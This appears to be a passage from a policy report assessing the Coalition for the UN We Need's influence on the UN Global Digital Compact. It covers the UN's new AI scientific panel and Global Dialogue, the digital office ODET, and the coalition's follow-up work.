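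That paper is one of well over a hundred in the United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, a list that runs from 2022 to April 2023. The list includes two of C4UN's partners, the Stimson Center (which referred the UN to eleven pages of a longer document) and Club de Madrid, but not C4UN itself. C4UN's interim text came out in May 2023, just after the last of these papers. The list does not cover the drafting rounds of 2024, so C4UN may have commented on the Compact later. C4UN does not appear to have sent a submission of its own to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new discussion forum, although some contributions may not be public.

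### One department or many forums

C4UN's texts support both a central UN department and open forums. People who work on digital policy often disagree over which should lead.

The argument for a department starts with how many bodies already deal with the subject. In 2023 C4UN listed the technology envoy, the World Summit on the Information Society, the Internet Governance Forum, two UN commissions, a training institute and an inspection unit, among others. A country with a handful of diplomats in New York cannot follow them all, while a large technology company can send people to whichever one matters. In *Global Digital Compact*, Gurumurthy and Chami attribute a governance deficit to the lack of a "global home" and doubt that the Compact would make up for it. A department would at least give governments one place to go. It would also answer to governments, which the public can sometimes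 vote out, and companies would have no seat in it.

Supporters of multistakeholder forums see that last point as a weakness. Many governments censor the internet or spy on their critics, and a department that answers to Member States answers to those governments too. Engineers, companies and researchers run the networks and understand the technology, so rules made without them may not work. The Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network, which advises governments on internet freedom, was already worried in its *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) that the Compact would move digital policy from the multistakeholder model towards talks among governments alone. It also objected that a UN policy brief came out before officials had analysed the public's input on the Compact.

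In 2023 the Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN) wrote that the top-down approach to agreeing on the proper use of online technology had "not been effective so far". It wanted to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to all sides but makes no binding decisions. C4UN had reason to favor such forums because they give civil society a place in the discussion, which it has to fight for in most UN negotiations. The department C4UN proposed soon afterwards is hard to reconcile with its criticism of the top-down approach.

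Open forums do not give everyone equal influence, because companies can afford more staff, research and travel than charities can. The Coalition for the UN We Need recognised this problem in a separate 2024 chapter on global governance, which warns against letting business play "an outsized role in the creation of global rules" and asks for legal limits on business involvement in the UN. The coalition didn't apply these points to AI, where a few companies hold most of the expertise and would be the main subject of any rules.

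The two proposals can still work together. A department could organise the meetings, do the research and help poorer countries to attend, while the forum stayed open to everyone. The Internet Governance Forum already works somewhat like this, with the UN's economic and social department providing its secretariat. The proposals conflict when somebody has to make a binding decision, such as whether a company may release a dangerous model. In the *People's Pact*, C4UN asks for internet governance with "ample protection from undue private or state interference". That is a reason to be wary of both companies and governments, but C4UN does not say which should have the final word.

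## What governments adopted and how much can be traced to the coalition

The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and the attached Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. There was no vote, according to the UN Digital Library, but some governments had objections. Before the summit, negotiators tried a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. More than ten governments objected to the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. At the opening of the summit, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact, with Belarus and North Korea among the sponsors, but the Assembly adopted the text anyway.

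C4UN got most of its general aims on digital policy, at least on paper. It did less well with its requests for new institutions.

| C4UN's demand | What governments agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A multistakeholder forum on AI and other emerging technologies | Paragraph 56(b): a Global Dialogue on AI Governance "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" | Partly met |
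| A UN Department of Digital Governance | Paragraph 72: a request for a proposal for an office "to facilitate system-wide coordination" | Partly met |
| The same rights online as offline | Paragraph 8(c): human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted online and offline" | Met |
| Universal internet access | Paragraph 10: "We commit to connect all persons to the Internet" | Met |
| Individual control and ownership of data | Paragraph 39(c): people should be able to give or withdraw consent and "choose how those data are used" | Partly met |

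"Met" means only that governments made the promise. They acknowledged in the Compact that 2.6 billion people still had no internet connection. The Compact's zero draft, from April 2024, included two targets that would have made the promise easier to check: a minimum speed of 10 megabits per second, and basic broadband priced at less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent of a country's people. Negotiators removed both numbers but left in a promise to refrain from internet shutdowns, which C4UN had also wanted.

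Governments offered consent and choice over data, but not ownership. They extended both to "individuals and groups", whereas C4UN had asked only for individual control. The AI dialogue only partly matches C4UN's proposed forum because it leaves out other emerging technologies. C4UN had also wanted the forum to build on the UNESCO and OECD texts on AI. Governments promised to take the UNESCO recommendation into account but did not mention the OECD's principles. They limited the Compact to the "non-military domain", which excluded C4UN's proposed treaty on autonomous weapons.

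### An office instead of a department

Under the zero draft, the General Assembly would have created a dedicated digital office with a presence in Geneva. In the final text, governments only asked the Secretary-General for a proposal covering the office's structure, location and staffing. The new office was to build on the office of the UN's technology envoy and take over its resources.

The result is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Its website lists work on the Compact, the scientific panel, the global dialogue, a network for building AI skills and an annual Digital Cooperation Day. C4UN did not specify what its proposed department would do, so the two cannot be compared more closely.

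ODET shares responsibility for digital policy with other UN bodies, although some campaigners wanted a single office to handle it. According to the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Pact Innovation Plan*, ODET co-leads the Secretary-General's working group on digital technologies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. ODET, the ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's office form a joint secretariat for the AI dialogue.

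### How the two AI bodies work

The Compact contained only a sentence on each of the AI bodies. Governments spent much of the next year working out the details, which they settled in General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. *UN AI Governance*, a guide by the human rights and technology group Global Partners Digital, explains the arrangement.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The UN invited candidates through an open call, the Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly approved it in 2026. The members serve as individual experts, not as delegates of their governments. Each year they assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and present a report to the global dialogue. The reports should help governments make policy without prescribing particular policies.

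Governments had the final say on who joined the panel, which limits its independence. That may be worth accepting if it makes governments in every region willing to read the panel's reports. The slower schedule is a bigger loss. The zero draft would have had the panel report every six months and give early warning where necessary. AI can change a great deal in a year, so an annual report risks describing systems that developers have already replaced.

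The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all Member States, which companies, civil society, academics and technical experts can also join. The co-chairs of the first one, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had the job of choosing the main topics and writing a summary. The discussion covers four areas:

- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical effects
- help for countries that lack AI skills, infrastructure and access
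- safe and trustworthy AI, and how to make different countries' rules compatible
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The dialogue's outcomes are not binding. Governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which gives it less political weight, as Global Partners Digital points out. But the summary is also easier to produce because no government can delete a sentence it dislikes. The summaries feed into later UN talks, including a high-level review of the Compact in 2027.

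Global Partners Digital rates the process as only "partly open" to civil society. Groups must register for each session, and admission to one does not guarantee admission to the next. They can send written comments if they cannot attend. This gives civil society a weaker position than C4UN had in mind when it asked for a forum to democratise technology.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

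The panel launched its first report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the resolution. The Indian news site Onmanorama (2026) describes it as preliminary. According to UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026), the findings fall into seven areas, including the direction of AI science, the economy, security and the environment, and human rights. IISD reported the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

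The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held during Geneva Digital Week from 6 to 10 July. Civil-society groups held their own meetings that week. On 8 July, 180 officials, campaigners, company representatives and academics met at the UN's Geneva headquarters, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together, Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance* (2026). The initiative, which brings companies and civil society together on freedom of expression and privacy, published a report of that meeting in August. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a discussion the initiative held immediately after the dialogue, with many participants from developing countries.

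### Where the two bodies came from

An agreement that matches a demand is only weak evidence that the demand led to it, especially when many people wanted the same thing. Better evidence of C4UN's influence would be an idea that appeared first in its texts, then reached a government or a UN official, and then appeared in a draft.

Of the measures governments adopted, the digital office comes closest to being traceable to C4UN. C4UN asked for a department in its input to the Pact's zero draft, and the Compact's zero draft included a dedicated office a few months later. But the UN already had a technology envoy with an office, and making it permanent was an obvious next step that needed no outside advice. C4UN had also sent its request to the diplomats in charge of the Pact, not to those writing the Compact.

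The case that C4UN influenced the AI forum is weaker. C4UN published its proposal in May 2023, the same month that Guterres set out his own plan in the UN policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). Guterres had drawn on more than a year of consultations, and named AI as one of three areas in urgent need of multistakeholder cooperation. He also wrote that people must be able to control their personal data, a year before C4UN asked for control and ownership. UN officials had heard the results of C4UN's New York forum in March 2023, so the coalition could have had some effect on the brief, but there was little time left to change it.

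Later in 2023 Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. In its interim report that December, the body listed regular assessment of "the future directions and implications of AI" as the first task of global governance. Governments used almost the same words in paragraph 55(a) of the Compact, just before they agreed to create the scientific panel. No phrase in C4UN's texts matches the AI provisions as closely, and C4UN never called for the panel.

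By April 2024 both bodies were in the Compact's zero draft. The draft called for the dialogue to include government AI safety institutes and to promote standards from the AI safety summits, which governments had begun to hold outside the UN. C4UN had proposed neither, so these ideas probably came from elsewhere.

Later changes took the text further from C4UN's version. The objective still covered emerging technologies as well as AI in May, in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev. 1* (2024), and in June, in its *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024). By September it covered only AI, so any attempt by C4UN or its allies to keep the wider scope failed.

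Specialist groups sent negotiators much more detailed advice. Global Partners Digital warned in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) that the section on digital public goods and infrastructure had too few conditions to protect human rights, and recommended additional wording. The final text describes digital public goods as ones that "adhere to privacy and other applicable international laws", a condition missing from the zero draft. This change partly addressed the group's objection. It does not prove influence, because governments or other groups may have asked for the same change, but it is better evidence than C4UN has for anything on AI.

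The negotiations on the Pact and the Compact were also closed to civil society, which had to rely on friendly governments for news, according to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Summit of the Future*. A C4UN member could have persuaded a diplomat privately without leaving any public trace, but the same is true of every group that lobbied the UN, so this possibility is no reason to credit C4UN in particular. C4UN most likely added its support to ideas that Guterres' staff, his advisers and specialist groups were already developing.

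### Should the UN do this at all?

The US government is the most powerful opponent of a UN role in AI governance, though it has not always opposed one. Under President Biden, it led the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI, and under President Trump it let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus. A month after that resolution, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour.

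Neither body can stop a company from training or releasing a model, so "centralised control" is the wrong description of them. The objection makes more sense as a worry that shared definitions and assessments could gradually become standards that American companies have to meet, with governments hostile to free speech helping to write them.

Negotiators had already made concessions to governments that feared the UN would become too strong. In the zero draft, governments would have recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting AI governance. In the final text, the role is "important", and the UN's work must "complement" what countries and other groups are doing. Negotiators also dropped a planned AI fund with a target of $100 million at launch, and instead asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing.

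These concessions strengthen another objection, that the UN bodies are too weak to be worth the effort. Governments already have many other places to discuss AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) notes that efforts to govern AI are multiplying, and proposes a roadmap with a clear sequence of steps so that the dialogue produces results. Otherwise, diplomats could meet every year and hear the panel's warnings without acting on them.

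Supporters reply that most countries have no seat in the other forums. Global Partners Digital argues that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe each cover a limited group of states, and that people in the Global South are among the most exposed to AI's harms but have had the least say. Speakers at a discussion of the new bodies, reported in *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), also said that the UN is the only place where all countries have an equal seat. They added that the design of the process would decide whether people see it as legitimate.

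A good argument for the panel and the dialogue is that they give a government with no AI experts of its own an assessment that no company paid for, and a chance to question the countries whose companies build the technology. This is a much weaker argument for relying on them to control dangerous systems. Companies in the United States and China develop the most capable models, so rules for those models will need the agreement of at least those two governments, and the United States has rejected the UN's involvement.

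### The coalition's work since the summit

Since the summit, C4UN has mainly tracked whether governments keep their promises. It helps run the Summit of the Future Information Clearinghouse, which publishes civil-society assessments of the Pact. Its partners in running the clearinghouse are Action for Sustainable Development, the Global Governance Innovation Network, the International Development Law Organization and the Present and Future Institute, according to IISD.

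In September 2025 the Clearinghouse published two reports. The first is an annual review of the Pact's five chapters and both annexes, including the Compact. The partners recommended ways to strengthen accountability and linked the Pact to UN80, a drive to make the UN more efficient and strengthen its finances. The second report presents a survey of more than 100 organisations. Respondents were "cautious but hopeful" about the Pact's potential, and the report calls for long-term funding and a meaningful role for young people and civil society. IISD's summary of the two reports does not mention AI. The organisations surveyed were already involved in the Pact's follow-up, so their hopefulness is not surprising, and their answers cannot show whether governments were acting.

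C4UN also took part in the early work on the Pact Innovation Forum, an informal platform that helps governments, UN officials and outside groups carry out the Pact. The forum is led by the Global Governance Innovation Network, which C4UN's co-chair Nudhara Yusuf has run. In *Pact Innovation Forum*, the network describes its services as research, informal meetings between officials and outside experts, tools for monitoring progress, and a community of people working on the Pact. C4UN was one of eleven organisations that moderated an online consultation for the project in March and April 2025. The network does not list C4UN as a host of any later event, though the Bahá'í International Community, a C4UN steering committee member, co-sponsored one that September.

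AI is a small part of this work. The network's plan lists twelve "ImPact Coalitions", groups of organisations that each follow one part of the Pact. One covers AI and cyber technology, focusing on the Compact's AI objective. It has between 50 and 100 member organisations, while the groups on peace and on future generations have more than 500 each. It is unclear what role, if any, C4UN has in the AI group.

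The Stimson Center, a C4UN partner, publishes its own assessments, which are not agreed positions of the coalition. Its *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* finds "slow yet visible headway" on the Pact, looks ahead to the official review in September 2028, and gives special attention to the environment. The *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* mentions growing fears about emerging technologies but focuses mainly on the UN's peace and security system.

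It is also unclear whether C4UN took part in the 2026 dialogue. Its members could have attended under their own organisations' names. C4UN is not among the named organisers of the large civil-society meeting on 8 July, and the groups that made detailed submissions were specialists. MAP-AI, a project to bring under-represented groups into talks on AI, spoke at a UN consultation in March (*Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, 2026). The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), formed to follow the UN's review of its information-society agreements, sent written comments in May. It had widened its remit early in 2026 to include the Compact and the new AI bodies.
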